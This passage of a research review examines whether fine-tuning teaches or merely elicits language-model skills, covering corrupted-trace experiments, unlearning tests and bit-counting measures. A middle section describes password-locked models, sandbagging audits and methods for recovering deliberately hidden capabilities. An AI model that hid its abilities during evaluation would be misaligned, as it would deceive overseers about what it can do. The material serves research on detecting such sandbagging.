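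In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched comparison of right and wrong reasoning. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several Qwen and Llama models, training on the wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain in mathematics that training on the right ones did. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the average difference between the two was about one point.

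The researchers also tested the models on the training problems themselves, where a model that had memorised its examples should repeat their mistakes. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved about 13% of these problems before training, 36.4% after training on right traces, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. It therefore improved greatly even on problems for which training had shown only wrong answers. One reason may be that wrong attempts at a problem often reach different answers, so there is no single wrong answer to memorise.

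Yu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Hypothesis, that training on long traces mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. Training could still teach something new under this hypothesis, because the habit of breaking a problem down and checking the result might be new to the model even if it already knew all the mathematics it applies.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller result that points the same way but is much less convincing. The goal was to shorten the answers of models that could already reason. Training on 1,000 traces of mixed quality gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition. Keeping only the 421 traces with right answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. But the filtered set was less than half the size, and the filter had removed many of the long traces on hard problems. Both versions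 also did far worse on AIME than the original model, which scored 73.3%. The experiment shows that filtering by answer can throw away useful examples, but it provides little evidence about whether wrong reasoning is harmless.

### Errors that do real harm

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) got a very different result in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, which reports the largest set of training runs on corrupted solutions. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of GSM8K's training solutions. Before training, they read about 600 of the model's own failed solutions and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted one type of mistake into correct solutions and carried it through to the end.

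One problem asks for the size of a class, and the correct solution contains the line "There are 6*2 = 12 students with brown eyes". The corrupted version reads "There are 6*2 = 10.41722 students with brown eyes" and gives a class size of 15.626 instead of 18.

The researchers varied the type of mistake, whether it came in the first or last calculation, and the share of corrupted examples, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Trained on clean solutions, the model scored 43.6%. The average fell steadily as the share of corrupted examples rose, reaching 13.8% when all of them were corrupted. The untrained model scored 22% with only one attempt, so training entirely on corrupted examples made it worse.

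This conflicts with the mild effects that both Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found, for several possible reasons. OLMo-2-1B is much smaller than most of the other models and may have had less skill to begin with. GSM8K solutions are short, so one mistake affects a larger share of the text. The errors were also consistent with each other from the point of insertion onwards, unlike random digits.

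Part of the fall in accuracy may not reflect a loss of skill. Training on correct steps with a wrong final answer did the most damage, and training on wrong steps with the right answer did the least. A model that learns to reason correctly but then write down a different number will fail every problem.

The results of further training support this interpretation. Misra and colleagues trained each corrupted model on the original problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. The average score returned to about 60% regardless of how many of the earlier examples had been corrupted, and even the worst model finished within 1.8 points of the one trained on clean solutions. A model's score before reinforcement learning was almost useless for predicting its score afterwards.

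In another test, the researchers replaced the solutions with eight false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, each laid out as a question, reasoning and an answer. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it was first fine-tuned on clean GSM8K solutions and 35.0% when it had no prior fine-tuning. Eight false sums can't teach arithmetic, so they must have helped by teaching the layout. The grading program accepted only answers in an exact format, so without the layout many correct attempts may have earned no reward.

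This doesn't mean the model could already solve 69% of the problems. Reinforcement learning ran for tens of thousands of steps with access to the right answers and may have taught the model a good deal. The contribution of the eight sums is clear, but it's uncertain how much of the rest came from reinforcement learning and how much the model could already do.

### Models that start with no skill

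All these experiments used models already trained on a lot of mathematics. To find out whether tolerance of errors depends on this, researchers need to run the same test on a model with no earlier training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*, training models of about 380 million parameters from random weights.

The task was to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, and recorded each cell as the algorithm considered it. The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct trace and path. For a second model, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze had the correct path but a trace from a different maze. They trained a third on mazes and paths alone.

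On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, the model trained on correct traces 79.9%, and the model trained on swapped traces 83.3%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with open, cave-like mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and the model trained on correct traces 56.2%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

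This is a serious problem for the argument from corrupted traces. The irrelevant traces helped as much as the correct ones, but the models had no skills before training, so the skill can't have been latent and the examples must have taught it. The correct paths supplied the information needed to solve mazes, and the traces helped in some way that did not depend on their meaning, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it had to commit to a path. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise consistency, because in a smaller experiment models trained on a set with a few swapped traces did worse than models trained on a set with every trace swapped.

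A later paper that shares two of its authors found a much less generous limit. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more:

| Traces in training | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
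|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| none | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Here, training on swapped traces worked slightly worse than training without traces. The model still scored fairly well overall because it could answer short problems without useful steps. On problems with 20 operations, it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. An irrelevant trace may be enough when the model can work out the answer internally, as it perhaps could with mazes, but not when it needs to write down intermediate results.

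However, scrambling a small part of each trace did no harm, even on problems harder than any in training. Scrambling more of it did increasing damage. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with random digits in a large pretrained model, where partial corruption did little harm but complete corruption severely hurt performance. The pattern can't be a sign of prior skill, since it also appears in models that had none. It may simply be how models learn from noisy text when the useful part is still more regular than the noise.

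Experiments with logic puzzles show that an existing model can also learn a good deal from answers alone. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out which is which from what the characters say about each other. Apart from OpenAI's o1, the best models of the time solved at most 70% of puzzles with two characters and 11% of those with eight.

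Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles with a given number of characters. Training on only questions and answers generally also improved scores on puzzles with other numbers of characters. The models had also memorised many of the training puzzles, and often failed when the researchers changed a single statement. The researchers report that adding reasoning steps to the training examples further improved results on new puzzles, even when the steps were wrong.

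In this task, a model can learn almost as much about the rules from some wrong answers as from right ones. The grader counts an answer as wrong if it misjudges any character, so a wrong answer to a puzzle with eight characters may still identify seven of them correctly.

### What tolerance of errors shows about latent skill

If a model improves as much from damaged examples as from intact ones, whatever the damage removed was not necessary for the improvement. But none of the successful experiments removed all the correct information. Traces with wrong answers contain many right steps, the swapped mazes came with right paths, and most digits can be random while the right digit is still the most common. By contrast, a model absorbs no useful bits from random labels, by the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose. To conclude that the skill was latent, we would also have to rule out that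 the model learned it from the correct information that was left.

Damage from corrupted examples is also poor evidence that the model lacked a skill. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve most MATH500 problems before it was trained on random digits and almost none afterwards, so the training suppressed a skill the model already had.

The better evidence of latent skill in these papers comes from testing the models before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per question from several of these models and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. On a set of olympiad problems, fine-tuning on 17,000 traces raised a model's score to about what it could already reach with 2 to 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts, improved only slightly. By Li and Liu's definition this is mostly elicitation, because training made the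 models reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time.

Yu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 only on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for the smaller model and 643 for the larger. Both models improved on other problems about as much as they did after training on 3,000 problems chosen at random. Learning new answers can't explain this improvement, but the reasoning traces came from another model, so they may still have taught a way of working that the two models had not used before.

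The maze result shows that we can't infer from a model's tolerance of errors whether a skill was latent unless we also know what the model could do before training and how many examples it needed. It doesn't show that a small corrupted set could teach competition mathematics from scratch, because the maze models needed 500,000 examples, while a few thousand were enough for the pretrained ones.

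## Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Researchers can only estimate what an ordinary model could do before fine-tuning. Instead, they can take a model that has a skill, train it to hide the skill, and then fine-tune it as though they didn't know the skill was there. Because they know the model still has the skill, they can measure how much training it takes to bring it out and how often fine-tuning fails to do so.

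### Locking a skill behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. To build one for programming, the researchers needed a strong and a weak source of answers. The strong source was a 7-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek, which they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak source was Pythia 1B, a much smaller model that they had trained to imitate the strong one so that it at least attempted the problems.

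They then fine-tuned another copy of the DeepSeek model on answers from both sources, using the strong model's answer if the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answer otherwise. The password was a sentence with no information about the task: "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts with weak answers contained some other phrase instead, so the model had to learn the password itself rather than respond to any extra text.

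The locked model's score with the password shows how much skill it has, and its score without the password shows how much of that skill is visible. An elicitation method has to raise the second score to the level of the first without using the password.

This set-up relies on a definition of having a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not supply the skill itself. For a test of translating French words, they would accept a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that includes a French-English dictionary.

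### One demonstration is often enough

The researchers locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models, without the password, on good answers to new problems and tested them on other problems.

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. The right letter out of four carries at most 2 bits, far less than a page of code can.

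One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so these results confirm that elicitation can take very little data. But the quality of the demonstrations mattered. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, scored higher than Llama 7B but often well below their own scores with the password, however many demonstrations they trained on. On the code-explanation task, even training on the reference explanations left a large gap, which closed when the researchers used the strong model's explanations instead. An evaluator who has only mediocre demonstrations may therefore underestimate a model, and collecting more of them may not help.

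Training on one kind of problem also recovered skill on others. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, worked as well as ones from the whole range. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one recovered skill on both. Transfer was usually strong even when each area had its own password, although on MMLU it varied by subject. Recovery on an untrained task is better evidence of elicitation than recovery on the trained one, because programming examples are unlikely to teach a model much competition mathematics.

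Further training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the locked model's scores on two of the four tasks. The locked model already imitated those answers, so it could not have learned a better method from them. The training itself may have disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it is a reason for caution because it suggests that these locks were somewhat fragile.

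### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Evaluators sometimes have no good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is right. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the cycle up to 50 times.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes, if the locked model was already right often enough. It worked less well in mathematics, because the model was imitating Pythia 1B and rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It failed to recover the skill when the researchers had trained a model to produce random tokens without the password. Yet a few good demonstrations brought out the same mathematical skill. A model that reinforcement learning fails to improve may still have the skill but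 never show it in its attempts during training.

Fine-tuning first on a few mediocre answers and then using reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

### Harder locks

The researchers had added these locks after pretraining, which might have made them easy to undo. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, applying a series of simple functions to a row of four numbers. They locked some models from the start of training and others only after the models had learned the task. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to recover the skill. The total was still small, but the difference shows that the amount of data needed depends on how a model came to hide the skill, as well as on whether it has the skill.

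For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant lock. They based it on circuit-breaking, a training method that here diverts the model's internal activity from its usual course when the password is missing. They compared three ways of recovering the skill: changing the prompt, fine-tuning, and steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its weights.

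On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to work better than using one alone, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) partly contradicts the low ranking of steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King tested a different kind of edit to internal activity on 11 password-locked models. On multiple-choice questions, the edits recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. In locked models released by Hofstätter's team, they recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of Mistral 7B but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. The edits did not restore coherent text in circuit-broken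 models. Fine-tuning therefore remains the better-supported choice for difficult cases.

These edits did not carry over between models with a skill hidden by a prompt and models with one hidden by fine-tuning. Two models can give equally bad answers for different internal reasons, so recovering a skill hidden one way is weak evidence about recovering one hidden another way.

Switching off parts of a model can also recover a hidden skill. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used prompts to make four models give wrong answers on MMLU. They then switched off a small share of the models' attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, and more than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. Switching off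 heads can't teach a model the answers to exam questions, so the recovered accuracy must have come from what it already knew.

### Skills that fine-tuning can miss

A skill that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their locked models had recently been trained on strong answers, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. A password is also a simple condition, whereas a real model might fail for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. They consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging.

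A skill hidden on purpose can stay hidden after a model is trained on the wrong task. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models and another team work out which ones were hiding skills. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were hiding skills. Both came from Llama 3.3 70B, but Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on a set of computer security exercises.

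After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the security exercises. After training on an example from a set of reasoning tasks, Oak improved by 7 points on those tasks but did not improve on the security exercises. The second team concluded that Oak was not hiding anything. Clymer notes in the post for Redwood Research that this can happen even when an evaluator splits a set of dangerous tasks at random, because the only task on which the model underperforms may end up in the test set.

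Clymer adds that a model may be able to learn a skill from material in its prompt even when adjusting its weights can't effectively teach it that skill. The post also gives an example of how a model's best strategy can differ from a human demonstrator's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants.

The format of the examples can matter too. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes an attempt to fine-tune the chat version of GPT-3.5 to choose good chess moves. Some versions of the training data put the whole game so far in a single message, while others put each move in its own message, alternating between user and assistant. The games were the same, and a person who knew chess could easily convert one format into the other.

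Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 made illegal moves about 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences among the single-message versions, but the models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. An evaluator who had tried only separate messages would have underestimated GPT-3.5 even after fine-tuning it. More data or more thorough fine-tuning might have closed the gap, since the experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gave the experimenter little control over how the weights changed.

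None of the fine-tuned versions made legal moves as reliably as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. That model made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time. Willison (2024) describes later experiments in which the blogger Dynomight used prompts to bring GPT-4o, a newer chat model, almost up to the Instruct model's level. Giving GPT-4o three examples of games and valid moves helped a lot, as did asking it to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. Three examples can't teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must already have had much of the skill.

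### Gains larger than the hidden skill

Taylor and colleagues also found the opposite problem, that fine-tuning can raise a score by more than the password does. Training on a single correct answer from a stronger model recovered all of the hidden performance in both Cedar and Oak when the answer came from the same task. But Oak's score on the security exercises rose by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 or so points could have come from further latent skill that the password did not bring out, or from something the example taught. The researchers also kept the model from the highest-scoring epoch, which would inflate the gain somewhat.

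Some models without a deliberately hidden skill also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on one example, and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. These gains made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

Most of the models also won nearly every game of tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game. Their opponent always responded to the same moves the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. One example can therefore teach a model to succeed at a task if the example contains everything the model needs.

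### Testing on facts that the training leaves out

One way to rule out teaching is to train the model on some of the hidden items and test it on others that it could not work out from the training items. If it recovers the test items, the training can't have taught them.

Deeb and Roger (2024) used this held-out test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the fact, or may still have it but no longer give it. Earlier work often measured how quickly a model relearned the missing facts, but Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 50 steps of training, nobody can tell whether 50 is few enough to show that the model still had it.

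They define removal more strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true date were 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the correct answer, Y, should be zero:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with the held-out test. They chose sets of largely independent facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. They defined the recovery rate as the accuracy on this test divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

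For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. A model that had lost all of this knowledge would still have a recovery rate above zero, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. This is far below 88%, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

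The test depends on the facts being independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for invented people and fine-tuned a model that had not been trained on any of them. Training on some of the birthdays raised its accuracy on the others to at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. They also trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, then hid some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, although the information was still in the first half. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

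Other sets of questions do not pass this check. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about invented authors. The model was released before the data about these authors was written, so it could not have learned the answers. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 of the questions still significantly improved its accuracy on the others. The questions must share patterns that make the right options easier to guess. A held-out test therefore needs a control model that never had the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) includes this control by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the data.

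Feng and colleagues also found that recovery could depend on how they scored the answers. When the models answered by choosing a letter, fine-tuning brought the unlearned models back to about their original accuracy. When they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, some models recovered less. A high multiple-choice score may therefore overstate how much knowledge has come back.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays and then applied three unlearning methods. For two of them, the recovery rate was below 35%. Those methods may have removed the birthdays or hidden them in a way that the test could not undo. Deeb and Roger point out that if each fact is hidden in a different part of the model's weights, training on some of the facts might not bring back the others.

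The test is harder to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger say it does not cover abilities such as programming, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. The closest equivalent is transfer between very different tasks, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with programming and mathematics, but even those tasks share some methods.

If researchers can't find independent items, they can at least limit how much a test could teach the model. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits. In one earlier experiment, a prompt of that length led a model to answer about 55% of some 1,300 multiple-choice questions correctly. Spelling out that many answers would take about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could have supplied them all, and the score alone can't prove that the model knew them. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set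 and report a budget for the information a test may add to a model, although they describe their own methods for measuring it as rough.

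## Counting the bits a model absorbs in training

Examples are a poor unit for such a budget because some carry far more bits than others. The password-locked models often needed one demonstration for programming but a few hundred for multiple-choice exams, yet the two skills may have taken about the same amount of training in bits. At 2 bits per answer letter, 300 exam answers carry 600 bits, and so does a single 400-token program if the model's loss on it averages 1.5 bits per token.

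How much information an example carries also depends on the model. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 99%, its loss on that letter is 0.0145 bits, and a thousand such letters carry less than 15 bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers that the model can only guess carry 1,000 bits. One reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens, with an average loss of half a bit per token, carries 2,500 bits.

Counting examples is even more misleading for reinforcement learning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) cites the argument that a right-or-wrong reward gives a model at most about one bit per attempt, while a written answer carries information in every token. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model attempted the sail problem 1,024 times at each step, so the rewards for that one example could have supplied up to 1,024 bits per step.

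Tan and colleagues also put random two-digit codes in the training data of a small Qwen model. The model stored 92% of the information in the codes when trained with supervised fine-tuning. It stored none with reinforcement learning, because it hardly ever guessed a correct code and so was almost never rewarded.

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length (EDL), which estimates how many of the bits in a set of training answers help the model predict new answers.

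### Sending a model by sending its training data

A model's loss on a text, measured in bits, is also about the length of the message needed to send that text to someone who has the same model. The sender and receiver can use a code that gives shorter strings of ones and zeros to text the model assigns higher probability. With the best such code, an answer with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, and −log₂ p is the model's loss on that answer.

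Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with a story about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model and Bob wants an identical one. He has the same starting model, the same training program and all of the training questions, but none of the answers. Alice could send him the finished weights, but there may be billions of them. Instead, she sends the answers:

1. Alice and Bob both run their current model on the next question.
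2. Alice sends the answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and Bob decodes it.
3. Both train on that question and answer in exactly the same way, so their models stay identical.

As the models improve, the answers take fewer bits to send. Once Bob has the last answer, he can run any further epochs by himself. The total bits Alice sends is the sum of the losses on the answers, each measured just before the models train on that answer. Memorising an answer therefore doesn't reduce the bits counted for it. This method is called prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential".

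Some of these bits don't make the model any better. Answers contain details that nobody could predict from the question, such as a choice between two equally good words, and Bob would need just as many bits for such details in the next set of answers. The finished model's loss on new examples is an estimate of this remaining cost, and EDL subtracts it:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

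Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 3.0 bits per answer and finish with a loss of 0.4. The first trains on four examples, with losses of 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. These total 5.0 bits, and subtracting the final loss over four examples, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 bits, gives an EDL of 3.4 bits. The second trains on a thousand examples, and its loss falls in a straight line from 3.0 to 0.4. Its average loss is 1.7 bits, so its EDL is about 1,700 − 400 = 1,300 bits.

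Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models, but the second absorbed almost 400 times as many bits in total. This suggests that training brought out an existing skill in the first model and taught the second a new one. The amounts per example were similar, at 0.85 and 1.3 bits.

Only the first pass through the data adds to what Alice has to send. If further epochs lowered the first model's final loss from 0.4 to 0.2 bits, its EDL would still rise from 3.4 to 4.2, because the model would have learned more useful structure from the same answers.

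### A target set in advance

EDL is a variation on surplus description length, which Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, proposed for a different purpose. They wanted to compare representations, which are the numerical descriptions that a neural network produces of an image or a sentence. They considered a representation good if a small classifier could learn a task from it easily. To measure this, they chose a target loss ε in advance and added up the amounts by which the classifier's loss exceeded it:

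SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. The sum stops growing once the classifier reaches the target.

Whitney and colleagues found that the plain code length, the total before any subtraction, can favour different representations depending on the size of the training set. They compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 training images, the plain code length favoured one from a network that had learned to compress the digits, but with about 32,000 it favoured one from a network trained on photographs, by more than a factor of two. Surplus description length avoids this problem by using a fixed target. With 60 images, no classifier had reached the target, so it gave lower bounds rather than a premature ranking.

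Subtracting a fixed target loss would require enough data to reach it, and the best achievable loss in fine-tuning is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that the model actually reached. This makes EDL computable for any dataset, but two EDL figures may then be measured against different final losses. EDL is zero both for a model that starts at 3.0 bits and learns nothing and for a model that could already do the task perfectly. A low EDL therefore means little unless the model has also improved, which is why Donoway and colleagues describe elicitation as a small EDL *relative to* the improvement in capability.

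Other researchers split the code length similarly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the excess over the final loss as the bits that describe the trained model, and the rest as the bits that describe the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the area under the loss curve above the final loss as a rough measure of how much structure a dataset contains, whether or not that structure is useful for any particular task.

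### Random answers and memorised facts

Donoway and colleagues use several toy mathematical models to show what EDL includes and how it should grow with the size of the training set.

In the simplest case, each answer is a random letter from A to D. A model that guesses evenly has a loss of 2 bits per answer, and training on a thousand answers doesn't help it predict the next, so its loss on new questions stays at 2 bits. The EDL is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0, however much computation the training used. If the model memorises the letters and becomes overconfident about new questions, its final loss might rise to 3 bits, and the EDL would be −1,000.

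This is a useful check, because a clearly positive EDL on shuffled answers would mean that the measure includes something other than the skill, such as the answer format. But it also means that EDL can miss a common kind of teaching. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on thousands of unfamiliar facts, learning them did not help it answer questions about other people and places. Leaving aside what the model learned about the format, the EDL on those questions would be close to zero or negative, even though the model had learned a great deal. Counting the facts would require testing the model on the same facts in different words.

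A related measure does count memorised answers. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the finished model's loss on the training answers instead of its loss on new ones. If a model has memorised a thousand random letters perfectly, their measure gives 2,000 − 0 = 2,000 bits, while the EDL is zero or less.

Yang and colleagues call their measure prequential regret. They prove that, under certain conditions, its expected value is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights. The proof doesn't cover models that fit their training data badly, or that memorise it so thoroughly that the weights almost determine the labels. Across 540 image classifiers, regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. High regret is therefore a sign of overfitting, unlike high EDL, which suggests that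 the model has learned something useful for new examples.

The two kinds of information can differ greatly in size. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 addition problems, which all follow the same rules. Compared with control models trained on other problems, it stored only about 193 bits specific to its own training answers, or about a tenth of a bit per problem.

### A rare skill

A second toy model concerns a skill that few questions require. Suppose one question in 200 requires it, and learning it saves 5 bits on each of those questions. The average loss then falls by only 5/200, or 0.025 bits. The skill also adds little to EDL, because EDL is based on average losses.

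If a model learns the one procedure that makes a weapon possible, a general chemistry test might show almost no change. The small EDL would not be evidence that training only brought out an existing skill, or that the model is safe. A safety evaluator interested in a rare skill needs training and test sets that concentrate on it.

### Many concepts to cover

The third toy model shows how teaching might produce a different pattern from elicitation. A task has K separate concepts, and the model knows none of them. One example is enough to learn a concept, and this saves Δ bits on every later question about it. If each example concerns a random concept, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

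EDL = KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Concepts seen | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 63 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 179 | 83 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.20 |

The first ten examples add little because most test questions concern concepts the model hasn't seen, so its loss on new questions is almost as high as before. Each further example adds more, until the model has seen most of the concepts and new examples begin to repeat old ones. EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept.

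If a model already has the concepts and training only has to identify the task, the first few examples supply nearly all of the useful information, so EDL per example falls as the training set grows. Donoway and colleagues propose that a steady fall suggests elicitation, while an early rise suggests teaching.

### Format before skill

The format of the answers can disguise this pattern. Suppose a model has to learn both a format and a skill. Its loss on the format falls from 2 bits to zero over the first 10 examples, and its loss on the answers themselves falls from 3 bits to zero over 1,000, both in a straight line. Adding up the losses gives:

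| Training examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 22 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1,513 | 1.51 |
| 5,000 | 1,513 | 0.30 |

Between 10 and 85 examples, EDL per example falls steadily, as expected in elicitation, but the model has barely begun to learn the skill and has absorbed almost none of the 1,513 bits. A researcher with only 85 examples could easily mistake this for elicitation unless they noticed that the answers had hardly improved.

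The same arithmetic shows that an early rise is not unique to teaching. Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 3.0 to 0.4 bits over just ten examples. EDL per example rises to about 1.4 bits at the tenth example and then falls. An experiment whose smallest training set has 16 examples will show only the fall. If a model learns everything from its first example, EDL per example never rises. When learning is gradual, the two regimes differ mainly in degree, by how late the peak comes.

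Donoway and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, since real training mixes all of them. Testing the idea means checking whether the patterns appear in real models.

### The experiments

*Bits That Count* reports experiments on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues, who preview the results, say the models were Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. TinyStories is a collection of simple stories for young children, so a model trained on it should know very little arithmetic or science.

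In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example brought out a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation as the training set grew, while in teaching it rose at first. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

These comparisons depend on knowing which models already had the skill, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

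This is the best evidence that EDL responds to prior knowledge, because the researchers changed what the model knew and kept the task the same. The size of the reduction may depend on what else the two tasks have in common. If the earlier training also taught the model how to format its answers, some of the reduction came from that. The test shows that a model with relevant knowledge needs fewer bits, but needing few bits doesn't prove that a model had such knowledge, because a simple skill that is entirely new might also need few.

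### How much fits in an adapter

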